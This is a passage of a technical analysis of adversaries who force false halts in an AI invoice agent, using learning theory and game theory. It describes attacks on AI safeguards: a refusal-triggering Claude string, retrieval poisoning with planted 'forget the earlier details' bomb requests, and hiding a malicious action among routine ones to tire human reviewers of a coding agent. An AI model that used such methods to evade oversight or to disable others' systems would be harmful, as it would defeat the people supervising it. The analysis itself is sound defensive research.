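A manager facing a flood of fakes may want to make the agent less sensitive. Suppose a slightly higher threshold lets through g ordinary invoices, each with a fraud probability of t. The company saves gS on halts and loses gtH to fraud. Without attackers, the two balance when t is S/H, the usual 1%. Now suppose that the change also prevents Δm hostile halts. The company saves a further SΔm, and the balance moves to

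t = (S/H) × (1 + Δm/g).

This formula does not include the total number of hostile triggers. Only the triggers that a higher threshold would prevent can justify raising it. If the attacker can make a fake look as alarming as necessary without extra effort or expense, a higher threshold would let more frauds through and prevent no hostile halts, so the best threshold is still 1%.

Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms from honest activity from nine to four a month but misses one real fraud in ten. Suppose also that the attacker has $25 a month to spend.

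| Situation | Monthly cost at the 1% threshold | Monthly cost at the stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | $1,000 | $1,490 |
| $25 buys 50 fakes at either setting | $6,000 | $6,490 |
| $25 buys 50 fakes at the 1% threshold but only 25 at the stricter setting | $6,000 | $3,990 |

Without an attacker, the stricter setting costs the company $490 more a month, and the difference is the same if an attack works equally well at both settings. If the stricter setting doubles the price of a fake, it saves the company $2,010. A rise from 50 to 56 cents would justify the stricter setting, because the attacker could then afford five or six fewer fakes.

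When a higher threshold doesn't affect the attacker's costs, raising it partway doesn't help the company. The company should keep the 1% threshold while fewer than 90 fakes arrive a month. If more arrive, it would lose less by ignoring the alarm, at least until fraudsters noticed.

Some real triggers work whatever the threshold is. Anthropic used to document a string that made its Claude models refuse every time, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains that anyone who could put the string into a document, a log or a shared chat that Claude read could stop Claude from responding. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, the refusals continued until someone cleared it. No threshold would have helped, because the string caused a refusal by design. Developers could filter it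 out, and Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, attacked systems that look up documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. They planted texts in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million documents. In the simpler version of the attack, each text began with a question a user might ask, so that the system would retrieve it, followed by an instruction to forget the earlier details and answer a new question about how to build a bomb. On one set of questions, eight models refused 65% to 97% of those they would otherwise have answered, and on another set they refused 25% to 65%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old.

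A request for bomb-making instructions would probably also set off a much less sensitive safeguard. The difficult part of the attack was getting the system to retrieve the text, and a higher refusal threshold wouldn't make that harder. Teaching the model to distinguish the user's request from the contents of a retrieved document might help more, since it would give the model better evidence for its decision.

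In other systems, such as accounts that lock after too many wrong passwords, a higher threshold does force an attacker to do more to trigger the fallback. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a similar effect for a guard that sends a coding agent's risky actions to a human reviewer. The attacker hides one malicious action among many routine ones, hoping the reviewer will be too tired to notice it. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse.

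A sensitive guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. With a less sensitive guard that sends 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100 routine actions. Turan puts the gain from the less sensitive guard at about twofold, although judging by the review rates, the attacker needs more than three times as many actions to reach the reviewer's limit. The less sensitive guard only delays the attacker, who succeeds about 80% of the time against both guards once there are 250 routine actions.

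The attacker in Turan's simulation uses only routine actions as filler. An attacker who could write harmless actions that looked risky enough to pass the higher threshold would tire the reviewer as quickly as at the lower one. The reviewer is also a mathematical model rather than a person, so the simulation shows how a higher threshold could help, but not how much it would in practice.

Raising a threshold can also reduce detection more than the size of the adjustment would suggest. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on prompts from real users, false positives fell back to about 5%. With Llama 2, however, the average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57%, even though the attackers were not adapting to the detector. For one family, lowering the false-positive rate from 7.6% to 5.4% cut detection from 100% to 11.4%.

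### Adversaries who want misses

Much of the research on classifiers under attack concerns an adversary with the opposite aim, evading detection. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses an email's words to estimate how likely it is to be spam. In one experiment, the spammer can add words at a cost of 1 each and gains 20 from every spam that gets through, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile.

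An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that checks, for each innocent-looking email, whether a spammer would have produced it by disguising a spam message. That filter missed only 93 and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two.

The invoice company can't expect such a complete recovery. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary can't alter legitimate messages and gains nothing when the filter blocks one. The spammer also has to keep the sales pitch, which limits the disguise and leaves content for the filter to analyse. Someone who only wants to halt the invoice agent has no pitch to preserve and can write whatever looks most suspicious. The same defence would also have to work in reverse, because the agent would have to discount warning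 signs in invoices that looked too suspicious, whereas the filter flags emails that look too innocent. An agent that did this would let obvious frauds through.

*Strategic Classification* (2015) studies people who spend money or effort changing their own data to get a favourable decision, and its method moves an ordinary classifier's boundary to allow for this. For example, if every loan applicant can add up to ten points to a credit score, the bank can raise the pass mark by ten. This works because each applicant can move the score only so far. A company whose attackers had similar limits could raise its threshold beyond their reach, but the planted bomb question suggests that attackers on language models often have no such limit.

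Work on performative prediction covers the more general case where a model's predictions change the data it later receives. Repeated retraining may or may not stabilize in that case. In Dalvi and colleagues' longer experiment, the filter's performance alternated between two levels because spammers kept abandoning certain words and returning to them. An invoice agent retrained every month on its latest alarms could similarly alternate between halting too often and paying fraudsters.

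In Barreno and colleagues' classification, the invoice agent's problem is an exploratory availability attack. Availability attacks usually get harmless inputs rejected, while integrity attacks get harmful ones accepted. One motive they suggest for an availability attack is a merchant's wish to have a security system block a competitor's customers. The fake invoices are "exploratory" because they target a finished system rather than its training data.

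In 2010, "The Security of Machine Learning" described exploratory availability attacks, which disrupt a learning system without influencing its training, as "not common". It suggested that attackers probably had easier ways to stop a service, such as flooding it with traffic. In its hypothetical example, an attacker sends malicious traffic that seems to come from a legitimate computer, and the security system blocks that computer. Language models have since made such attacks more practical, because many of them read web pages, files and emails that strangers can write. Suo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues have all shown how planted text can turn a safeguard against its users.

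### When ordinary data is good enough

A threshold tuned on ordinary data is adequate for the many systems that have few attackers. Two fakes a month would cost the invoice company $200 and lower the share of alarms that are real from 10% to 8.3%. The stricter setting would cost an extra $490 a month, more than it could save even if it deterred both fakes. The company would do better to check that its ordinary data are representative, because the mismatch Tehabsim and colleagues measured would add 12 to 40 false alarms a month even without an attacker.

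Expensive triggers have the same effect. If a convincing fake cost $50 to make and send, leverage would be 2, and an attacker would have to spend $4,500 a month to wipe out the alarm's value. Few people with a grudge would pay that. Someone with a financial interest in the halt might, but the company could then look for that interest and remove it.

*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compares two ways for a firm to set its fraud detection software. One treats fraudsters' behaviour as fixed, as the S/H rule does, and the other assumes that they respond to the settings. Accounting for their responses usually costs the firm less, because treating their behaviour as fixed often makes the software too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But the fixed-behaviour method costs the same or less when both methods lead to similar settings and neither side sees the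 other's choice before making its own. It also needs only an estimate of how common fraud is, while the other method requires knowing what fraudsters gain and lose, which is hard to find out. The analysis concerns people committing fraud, so it supports the invoice company's case only by analogy.

In a reply, *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) argue that ordinary decision analysis can often handle strategic opponents just as well, provided the decision-maker includes a forecast of how the opponent will behave. For the invoice company, that means estimating how many fakes would arrive at each possible threshold and choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If the estimate is the same at every threshold, the best threshold is again 1%, unless there are enough fakes to make ignoring the alarm cheaper.

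The same comparison applies to defences other than the threshold. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides each side's costs into one-time costs and costs that grow with use, much like the attacker's search cost and trigger cost. A system of supplier accounts that cost the company $500 a month would cost more than it saved against two fakes a month, but it would save money if it stopped more than five.

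The company cannot easily predict how many fakes to expect. A year without hostile triggers is weak evidence about the next month if anyone with $45 and a template can send 90 of them. The company can keep its 1% threshold and decide in advance how many halts should prompt an investigation. At 30 halts in a month, for example, the alarm would still be worth $7,000, and the attacker would have spent about $10.

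## How many false stops an adversary can force

So far, each fake invoice has halted the agent as easily as the one before. But a person checks every halted invoice, and an agent that learned from those checks might stop falling for the same kind of fake. If it learned quickly enough, the attacker would run out of invoices that could halt it. Learning theory shows when this can happen, and the limits it sets on the number of false stops hold even if triggers cost the attacker nothing.

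The relevant field is online learning, in which a program receives inputs one at a time, responds to each, and may then receive the right answer. To prove guarantees that hold against attackers, theorists let an adversary choose some or all of the inputs. Abstention means answering "I don't know", which for the invoice agent means halting. Regret measures how much worse the program does than a benchmark, such as a human mentor.

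How much an attacker can exploit an agent's paralysis depends on how the number of abstentions grows with the number of inputs, T. If the number has a fixed limit, the attacker eventually can't force any more. If it grows in proportion to T, the attacker can make the agent abstain on the same share of inputs indefinitely. If it grows like √T, the attacker can always force more abstentions, but 100 times as many inputs produce only ten times as many abstentions.

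### A learner that is never wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learner called KWIK. The learner starts with a class of possible rules, and an adversary picks the true rule from that class and chooses every input. For each input, the learner must either answer to within a set accuracy or abstain. After abstaining, it observes the answer, perhaps with some noise. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen level. The total number of abstentions must also stay below a limit that does not depend on how many inputs arrive.

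If the class of rules is finite and there is no noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits what it has seen and answer only when they all agree. When they disagree, it abstains, and the correct answer then eliminates at least one rule. With N rules, it therefore abstains at most N − 1 times.

Li and colleagues' example is a bar where one unknown patron starts fights unless another, a peacemaker, is present. In a similar example with invoices, each invoice can carry up to three marks: an order number, a request for urgent payment and a new bank account. One mark signals fraud unless a second is also present. The agent does not know which marks play these two roles, so there are six possible rules. The true rule is that a new account signals fraud unless there is also an order number. An attacker who knows this can send four harmless invoices, each of which halts the agent.

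| Marks on the invoice | Remaining rules that call it fraud | Rules left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | 2 of 6 | 4 |
| Order number, urgent | 1 of 4 | 3 |
| Order number, new account | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| Urgent | 1 of 2 | 1 |

The attack costs the company $400 and then stops working, because by then the agent has identified the rule. No other sequence can force more than four halts, since the first check always eliminates at least two rules.

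A limit on false halts can still be high. With 20 marks there are 380 possible rules and up to 379 halts, which would take 126 of the month's 160 working hours. Other classes of rules allow far more. Suppose an invoice is fraudulent only if it carries every mark in some unknown set. If the true set is all 20 marks, an attacker can send every smaller combination, starting with the smallest. All of them are harmless, but the agent can't rule out fraud when each new one arrives, so it halts more than a million times. At 480 halts a month, the attack would last over 180 years.

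Li and colleagues note that a learner allowed to guess does much better on this class. If it answers "harmless" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most 21 mistakes here, one more than the number of marks. Most of the false stops therefore come from requiring the learner never to be wrong.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out how many halts an agent can avoid if it is allowed a few mistakes. Suppose invoices are fraudulent at or above an unknown cut-off, which could be any of the million whole-cent amounts up to $10,000. An attacker can send an invoice for one cent, then two cents, and so on. An agent that must never be wrong halts on each one because that amount might be the cut-off, so the attacker can force 999,999 halts.

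If the agent is allowed one mistake, it counts how many of the remaining rules support each verdict and halts only if both counts are at least 1,000. Otherwise it goes with the majority. Each halt eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so there are at most 1,000 halts before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, and the agent can then use the never-wrong method, which adds fewer than 1,000 halts. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where a second egg allows bigger jumps between floors.

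With N rules and k permitted mistakes, their method abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. The table applies this bound to the million cut-offs and counts each mistake as a $10,000 loss.

| Mistakes allowed | Most halts an attacker can force | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | about $100 million |
| 1 | 2,000 | $210,000 |
| 2 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 126 | $42,600 |
| 5 | 60 | $56,000 |
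| 20 | 0 | $200,000 |

A refinement cuts the 2,000 false stops to about 1,414, but the guarantee in the table with the fewest false stops is still the one that accepts three mistakes. An attacker can force by far the most false stops when the agent insists on never paying a fraud.

This method has to keep track of every rule, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast method for the case where an invoice is fraudulent if it carries any mark from an unknown set. The agent rejects any invoice with a mark already known to signal fraud. Otherwise, it rejects an invoice with two or more unresolved marks and halts for an invoice with one. When a rejected invoice proves harmless, the agent clears all its marks. With 20 marks, an attacker can force at most 20 false halts and wrongful rejections combined, and the agent never pays a fraudulent invoice. There are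 about a million possible rules both here and in the case where fraud requires a whole set of marks, so the form of the rule can matter more than the number of possible rules.

### When halting on hostile inputs is free

If the cut-off could be any number, even a fraction of a cent, there is no limit to how many false stops the attacker can force. The attacker can always choose an amount between the largest known harmless invoice and the smallest known fraud, so the agent must either halt or risk a mistake. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues avoided this problem in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) by changing what counts as an error.

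In this model, ordinary inputs come independently from a fixed source, and an adversary inserts as many others as it likes. The learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. The correct answers always follow one fixed rule. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

In the cut-off problem, the agent can avoid mistakes by halting for every amount in the uncertain gap. At most two of the ordinary invoices seen so far can lie next to the gap, so the chance that the newest is one of them shrinks as more arrive. Over T inputs, the agent halts unnecessarily for at most about 2 log T ordinary invoices, or about 14 in a month with 1,000 invoices.

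For more complex rules, the bounds depend on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can sort in every possible way. A single cut-off has d = 1, because it can't call the smaller of two invoices fraudulent and the larger harmless. If the learner knows the source of ordinary inputs, Goel and colleagues guarantee at most d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected wrongful abstentions. If it doesn't, their bound on mistakes and wrongful abstentions combined is √T, up to a logarithmic factor, for classes with d = 1.

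These bounds are of limited use to the invoice company because the chosen penalty doesn't penalize abstaining on a hostile trigger. The attacker could aim three fake invoices an hour at the uncertain gap and keep the agent halted all month, and only about 14 halts would count as wrongful. The bounds limit how often an attack makes the agent halt for other people's invoices, and set S to zero for the attacker's own.

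That is reasonable if a halt delays only the input that caused it. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a computer processor that guesses a program's next step to save time. If it declines to guess, the program runs at its normal speed. The invoice agent could get closer to that by setting doubtful invoices aside and processing the rest, but each one set aside would still take $40 of the reviewer's time. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, say it is essentially necessary to let a learner abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, because it can achieve so little when most inputs may be hostile.

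### What it is worth to know ordinary data

Research in 2026 has nearly settled how many ordinary inputs an attacker can disrupt in this model. When the learner knows the source of ordinary inputs, Blanchard and colleagues' method abstains on at most two of them in expectation, however long the attack lasts.

The method assigns a number to the uncertainty that remains among the rules. For each new input, it calculates what that number would become under each verdict. If both results would exceed three-quarters of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the verdict that would leave more uncertainty, so a mistake reduces the number by at least a quarter. Because the number's starting value is bounded and it can't fall below one, the method can make only a limited number of mistakes. Ordinary inputs seldom leave both results high, so wrongful abstentions are rare.

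For d = 1 and a year's 12,000 invoices, fakes included, the guarantee allows at most 32 mistakes and two wrongful halts. A different setting lowers the limit on mistakes to 16 but raises the limit on wrongful halts to 240. If a mistake costs $10,000 and a halt costs $100, the second guarantee is much cheaper in the worst case, although it looks worse as a defence against wrongful halts.

A learner that doesn't know the source can't avoid some disruption. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that even for a class with d = 1, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions over T inputs must grow at least as fast as √T. Their adversary divides the inputs into about √T blocks, each with its own kind of input, and picks one block at random to be the ordinary data. The learner can't tell which block it is. If it abstains on an input, the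 chance that the input was ordinary is about 1 in √T, and if it answers, the chance of a mistake is similar, so the expected total over T inputs is about √T errors.

Yu and Blanchard gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Its combined error could grow like T^(3/4). In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. With d = 1 and constants ignored, √T comes to 32 errors in a month of 1,000 invoices, 110 in a year and 346 in ten years. That is about 3% of all invoices over the month and 0.3% over the ten years.

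Clean records from before an attack can therefore make the difference between a fixed number of wrongful halts and one that keeps growing. But they do not fully replace knowledge of the source. Edelman and Goel point out that the 2023 method needs exact answers to questions about the source, and that estimating those answers from samples could take an enormous amount of data.

### Checking inputs in batches

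An agent that can wait can also look at a whole batch of inputs before deciding which to reject. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) train a classifier on ordinary examples, then let an adversary with full knowledge of the classifier choose the entire test batch. The learner sees the batch without the correct answers.

An attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal on its own, but a cluster of them in one batch is suspicious. The method looks for alternative rules that agree with the classifier on the training data but disagree with it on much of the batch, and it rejects the inputs where they disagree. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, a version trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly adversarial examples or capitals.

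With n training examples, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate for ordinary inputs add up to about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the sum is about 1%. Without an adversary, the corresponding figure is 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable.

These guarantees ensure that the batch's rejection rate exceeds the rate for ordinary inputs by no more than the statistical distance between the two sources. The batch's rate can still be high, because rejecting most of a hostile batch may be correct. If 90 of 1,090 invoices are fakes, the guarantees allow the rejection rate to rise by about 8 percentage points. A company that processed invoice payments once a day could have a reviewer check a cluster of near-identical fakes once instead of 90 times. This would reduce the number of halts but delay every invoice, including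 the urgent ones.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

A company can survive three fraudulent payments, but some systems can't recover from a single serious error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and otherwise gets no feedback. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

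In general, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The inputs need not be chosen cleverly. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, and the safe action in each section is unrelated to the safe action in the others. Suppose a million inputs are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, then after about 450,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

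Both the regret and the rate of questions can fall to zero under stronger assumptions. One is local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor considers right for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Another is that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that always has to answer. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary's inputs contain some randomness, which stops the adversary from choosing exact points. The agent mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's past answers, and asks the mentor when an input is too different from every earlier case where the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

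*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions can't be undone. Its bounds cover every question the agent asks, including those that hostile inputs provoke, so they apply directly to exploitable paralysis.

The fall towards zero may be extremely slow, however. If ten numbers describe each input, the 2025 bound for avoiding catastrophe limits the share of inputs that prompt a question to roughly T^(−1/22) after T inputs. Ignoring constants, that limit is still 53% after a million inputs and reaches 1% only after 10^44. A real agent might ask much less often than this worst case. An attacker can also raise the bound by sending inputs unlike any the agent has met. Part of the bound grows with the tenth power of the spread of inputs, so doubling the spread multiplies that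 part by 1,024.

### When an attack runs out

| Result | Which stops it counts | Growth over a long attack | Effect on paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, finite class of rules | All | Fixed limit | The attack runs out |
| Blanchard and colleagues, ordinary source known | Those on ordinary inputs | Fixed limit | Disruption of others runs out, but the attacker's own inputs may still cause stops |
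| Blanchard and colleagues, source unknown | Those on ordinary inputs | About √T in the balanced case | Disruption of others takes a shrinking share |
| Plaut and colleagues, with their assumptions | All | Slower than T | The share falls to zero, perhaps very slowly |
| Plaut and colleagues, general case | All | In proportion to T, or near-certain catastrophe | The attack need never run out |

If the number of false halts is limited to B, the company loses at most $100 × B in total, whatever the attacker's budget. It takes 90 fakes to cancel one month's benefit from the alarm, so if B is below 90, the whole attack does less damage than the alarm prevents in a month.

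Such a limit doesn't apply to the invoice agent. These models mostly assume that the input determines the right answer, but the agent's alarming invoices look alike whether they are real frauds, honest oddities or fakes. The reviewer tells them apart with information the agent lacks, such as a phone call to the supplier. However much the agent learns from the halts, it must either keep halting for all such invoices or start paying fraudulent ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a small departure from the assumption can greatly weaken the guarantee. If the best available rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below about 10%.

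The true rule must also stay the same. In the example with three marks, the agent learns to pay any invoice that has an order number. A fraudster who discovers this will add one. Human opponents can change what a mark means, which the adversaries in these theorems can't do.

Many deployed agents do not learn from their stops. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed between updates, so a trigger that works today will work equally well tomorrow. The string that made Claude refuse, for example, kept working until Anthropic patched it. The number of stops then grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Storing every input that a reviewer has cleared would prevent stops from exact repeats, but an attacker can reword a text endlessly. Local generalisation is also doubtful for language and payments, since changing one digit of an account number can turn an honest invoice into a fraud.

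A company can set a fixed limit on false halts without relying on the agent to learn, for example by suspending a supplier's account after three fakes. With 200 suppliers, an attacker who took over every account could force at most 600 halts, at a cost of up to $60,000. The attack would then stop until the company reopened the accounts.

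## Setting the threshold when attackers respond to it

A company can limit an attacker by closing a supplier's account after three fakes. An attacker may also choose to use fewer fakes, because a fake that the company ignores is wasted money. The number of fakes then depends on how the company responds to alarms, and the company's best response depends on the number of fakes. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way.

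Suppose the attacker gains $5 from each halt (g) and still pays 50 cents for each fake (k). This would be true of someone who values each dollar the company loses at five cents, and so would carry out any griefing attack with a factor of at least 20. The attacker can make a fake look as alarming as necessary, so a higher threshold would not keep the fakes out. The company can instead choose the probability, q, that the agent halts when its alarm goes off. Otherwise, the agent pays the invoice.

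The two results below are not published findings. They follow from these assumptions and a few others. The attacker can send any number of fakes, and both sides know all the figures. The reviewer catches every fraud the agent halts for, and a fake that the agent ignores does no harm. There are still one real fraud and nine honest invoices that look like fraud each month.

### When neither side moves first

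A fake earns the attacker q × g on average, so sending one is worthwhile if q is above k/g, which is 10%. The company's best choice depends on whether more than 90 fakes arrive in a month, the break-even point from the calculation of the attacker's bill.

If the company always halts, the attacker floods it with fakes. The company then does better by ignoring its alarms, so the attacker stops sending fakes, and the company has a reason to start halting again. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, is for the company to halt at 10% of alarms and the attacker to send 90 fakes.

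The agent then halts for ten of the month's 100 alarms, at a cost of $1,000. The real fraud gets through nine times in ten, for an expected loss of $9,000. The total is $10,000, or hH, which is what the company would lose with no alarm. The attacker spends $45 on fakes and gains $45 from the nine halts they cause, and so removes the alarm's entire benefit while breaking even.

Making fakes more expensive doesn't help the company in this equilibrium until a fake costs as much as the attacker gains from a halt. When each fake costs $4, the company halts at 80% of alarms, but the attacker still sends 90 fakes. The halts cost $8,000 and the missed frauds $2,000, again $10,000 in total. The total stays the same because halting and ignoring cost the company the same in equilibrium, so no mixture of the two can cost less than ignoring every alarm.

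### When the company commits first

The company can do better by moving first. Suppose it sets the agent to halt at just under 10% of alarms, chosen at random, and lets everyone know. Each fake now loses money on average, so the attacker sends none. This is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing a reply. The company's monthly loss becomes

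q(h + f)S + (1 − q)hH = $10,000 − q × $9,000,

with q just under k/g.

| Cost of a fake | Share of alarms the agent halts for | Monthly loss if neither side moves first | Monthly loss if the company commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 10% | $10,000 | $9,100 |
| $1.00 | 20% | $10,000 | $8,200 |
| $2.50 | 50% | $10,000 | $5,500 |
| $4.00 | 80% | $10,000 | $2,800 |
| $5.50 | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

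When a fake costs the attacker 50 cents, random halting recovers only $900 of the $9,000 that the alarm is worth in a month without attackers. When a fake costs $4, random halting recovers $7,200. At $5, the agent can halt at every alarm instead of at random, and the loss returns to $1,000. The $5 deposit for unfamiliar senders would achieve this.

The company recovers a share k/g of the alarm's value. In this example g is a twentieth of the stopping cost, so the share equals 20 divided by leverage. It is 10% at the invoice agent's leverage of 200 and 80% at a leverage of 25.

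The commitment is also hard to keep. Once the fakes stop, one alarm in ten is a real fraud again, so ignoring an alarm loses $1,000 on average, while halting costs $100 and would prevent that loss. A manager who considers the alarms one at a time will want to halt for all of them, and the fakes will return. Software that applies a random rule might keep the commitment longer than a manager would.

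Ignoring alarms makes sense only against an attacker who can send many fakes. If the agent halts at every alarm, the company loses $1,000 a month plus $100 for each fake. This total is below $9,100 as long as fewer than 81 fakes arrive.

The calculation holds real frauds at one a month, but fraudsters can hear the announcement too, and a company known to ignore nine alarms in ten is an attractive target. If the policy drew in one more fraud a month, the expected loss would rise from $9,100 to about $18,100.

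### Attackers who want to go unnoticed

Most published work on setting thresholds against a strategic opponent concerns attackers who, like fraudsters, want to avoid triggering an alarm. In *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Laszka, Abbas and colleagues study a defender with several computers, each with its own intrusion detector. The defender sets the thresholds first. The attacker then chooses which computers to attack, and stays hidden only if none of their detectors raises an alarm. The model assumes that the attacker knows the defender's settings, following a long-standing principle of security design.

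At the defender's best settings, every computer belongs to at least one of the attacker's equally good choices of target, which resembles the balance in the invoice game. If a computer didn't, the defender could make its detector less sensitive and reduce false alarms without helping the attacker. Using the same threshold everywhere raised the defender's losses by at least 8% compared with the settings that Laszka and colleagues found for a three-computer example, and by at least 18% for a water network with 18 sensors.

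*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) uses a water network to study the timing of attacks. The attacker tampers with pressure sensors and does more damage when people use more water. The defender sets the detector's sensitivity, and the attacker, knowing this setting, chooses when to start. A more sensitive detector notices the attack sooner but raises more false alarms.

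| | False alarm costs 7 | False alarm costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best detection delay | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Attacker's best starting time | Hour 10 | Hour 9 |
| Damage from the attack | 91 | 99 |
| Defender's total loss | 171.30 | 181.86 |

When each false alarm causes a larger loss, the defender accepts slower detection and the attacker does more damage. That extra damage makes up about three-quarters of the increase in the defender's loss. The rest comes from false alarms, which cause a larger total loss even though there are fewer of them.

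Ghafouri and colleagues also let the defender change the threshold during the day, at a cost of 10 per change. When a false alarm costs 8, the best plan is to make the detector very sensitive around midday, when demand is high, and much less sensitive in the morning, which reduces the total loss to 138.88. In their model, a false alarm costs the same at any hour, and nobody causes one deliberately. An attacker who wanted false alarms would probably aim for the sensitive hours, when they would be easiest to provoke.

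Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which attacker and defender move simultaneously. The defender sees a user's behaviour but doesn't know whether the user is an attacker. The attacker decides how hard to attack and incurs a fixed penalty if caught, but still keeps the reward.

If the attacker knew the threshold, it could stay just below it, so the defender has to choose the threshold at random. In one example, the attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gaining 1 per hit, and loses 120 if detected. Over most of the range it uses, the defender gives each threshold a probability of 1/120. One more hit then gains the attacker 1 and adds a 1/120 chance of losing 120, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one number of hits to another. Similarly, the 10% halting rate in the invoice game leaves the attacker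 with no reason to prefer sending a fake to not sending one, or the reverse.

When Dritsoula and colleagues raised the penalty for false alarms, the defender shifted towards higher thresholds. The attacker responded by attacking harder, and its payoff rose while the defender's fell. The attacker's payoff rose in steps, so small changes in the penalty often left it unchanged.

Dritsoula and colleagues say that the model cannot represent spam filtering, because a spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. It does not fit invoice fraud either, because a fraudster gains nothing from an invoice that the reviewer rejects. But Ghafouri and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. The reasoning is that the more a defender suffers from false alarms, the more real attacks it will let pass to avoid them.

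In all three games, the attacker loses when an alarm goes off. The attacker who wants to halt the invoice agent wants the alarm to go off and spends resources to trigger it. The advice to tolerate more missed attacks when false alarms do a lot of harm assumes that the false alarms come from honest activity. An adversary who is causing them may want the defender to follow that advice.

### False alarms as preparation for a real attack

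An adversary can pursue both aims in turn, first setting off the alarm until people stop responding and then striking. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, which Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues wrote while redesigning LOCKSS, describes the first stage. LOCKSS is a system in which libraries keep copies of online journals and repair one another's damaged files. The paper sorts adversaries by intention, and its "Nuisance" adversary repeatedly sets off intrusion alarms to discredit the system, without trying to damage it or prevent it from working. One purpose might be to get administrators to disable or ignore the alarms before another kind of attack.

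Rosenthal and colleagues list a separate "Attrition" adversary, who wants to keep a system down long enough to hurt the organisation that relies on it. The two adversaries are distinct in LOCKSS because an alarm there does not stop the system. In a system that halts at every alarm, either adversary can use the same fake invoice, and the company may be unable to tell from the fakes which kind it faces.

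Burglars have used the method too. *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a news report about thieves who set off an art gallery's alarm several times without going in. The guards investigated, found nothing and disabled at least one alarm. The thieves then entered through a balcony door. Readers of the post added similar stories, which are only anecdotes. In one, robbers drilling into a Swedish bank vault set off its vibration alarm six or seven times over a weekend, and the security company decided the alarm was faulty and switched it off.

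The fraudster who used 100 fakes to corrupt the agent's retraining could instead use them to wear down a manager. If the manager turns off the halts and the next invoice is a real fraud for $10,000, each fake has earned the fraudster about $100, not $5.

Random halting cannot deter this person. With g at $100 and k at 50 cents, the company would have to ignore 99.5% of its alarms to make the fakes unprofitable, and the fraud would then get through without any fakes. One of Schneier's readers suggested answering an alarm only if a coin comes up heads. That would deter the attacker who gains $5 per halt only if each fake cost at least $2.50, and it would let half of all frauds through even if the fraudster sent no fakes.

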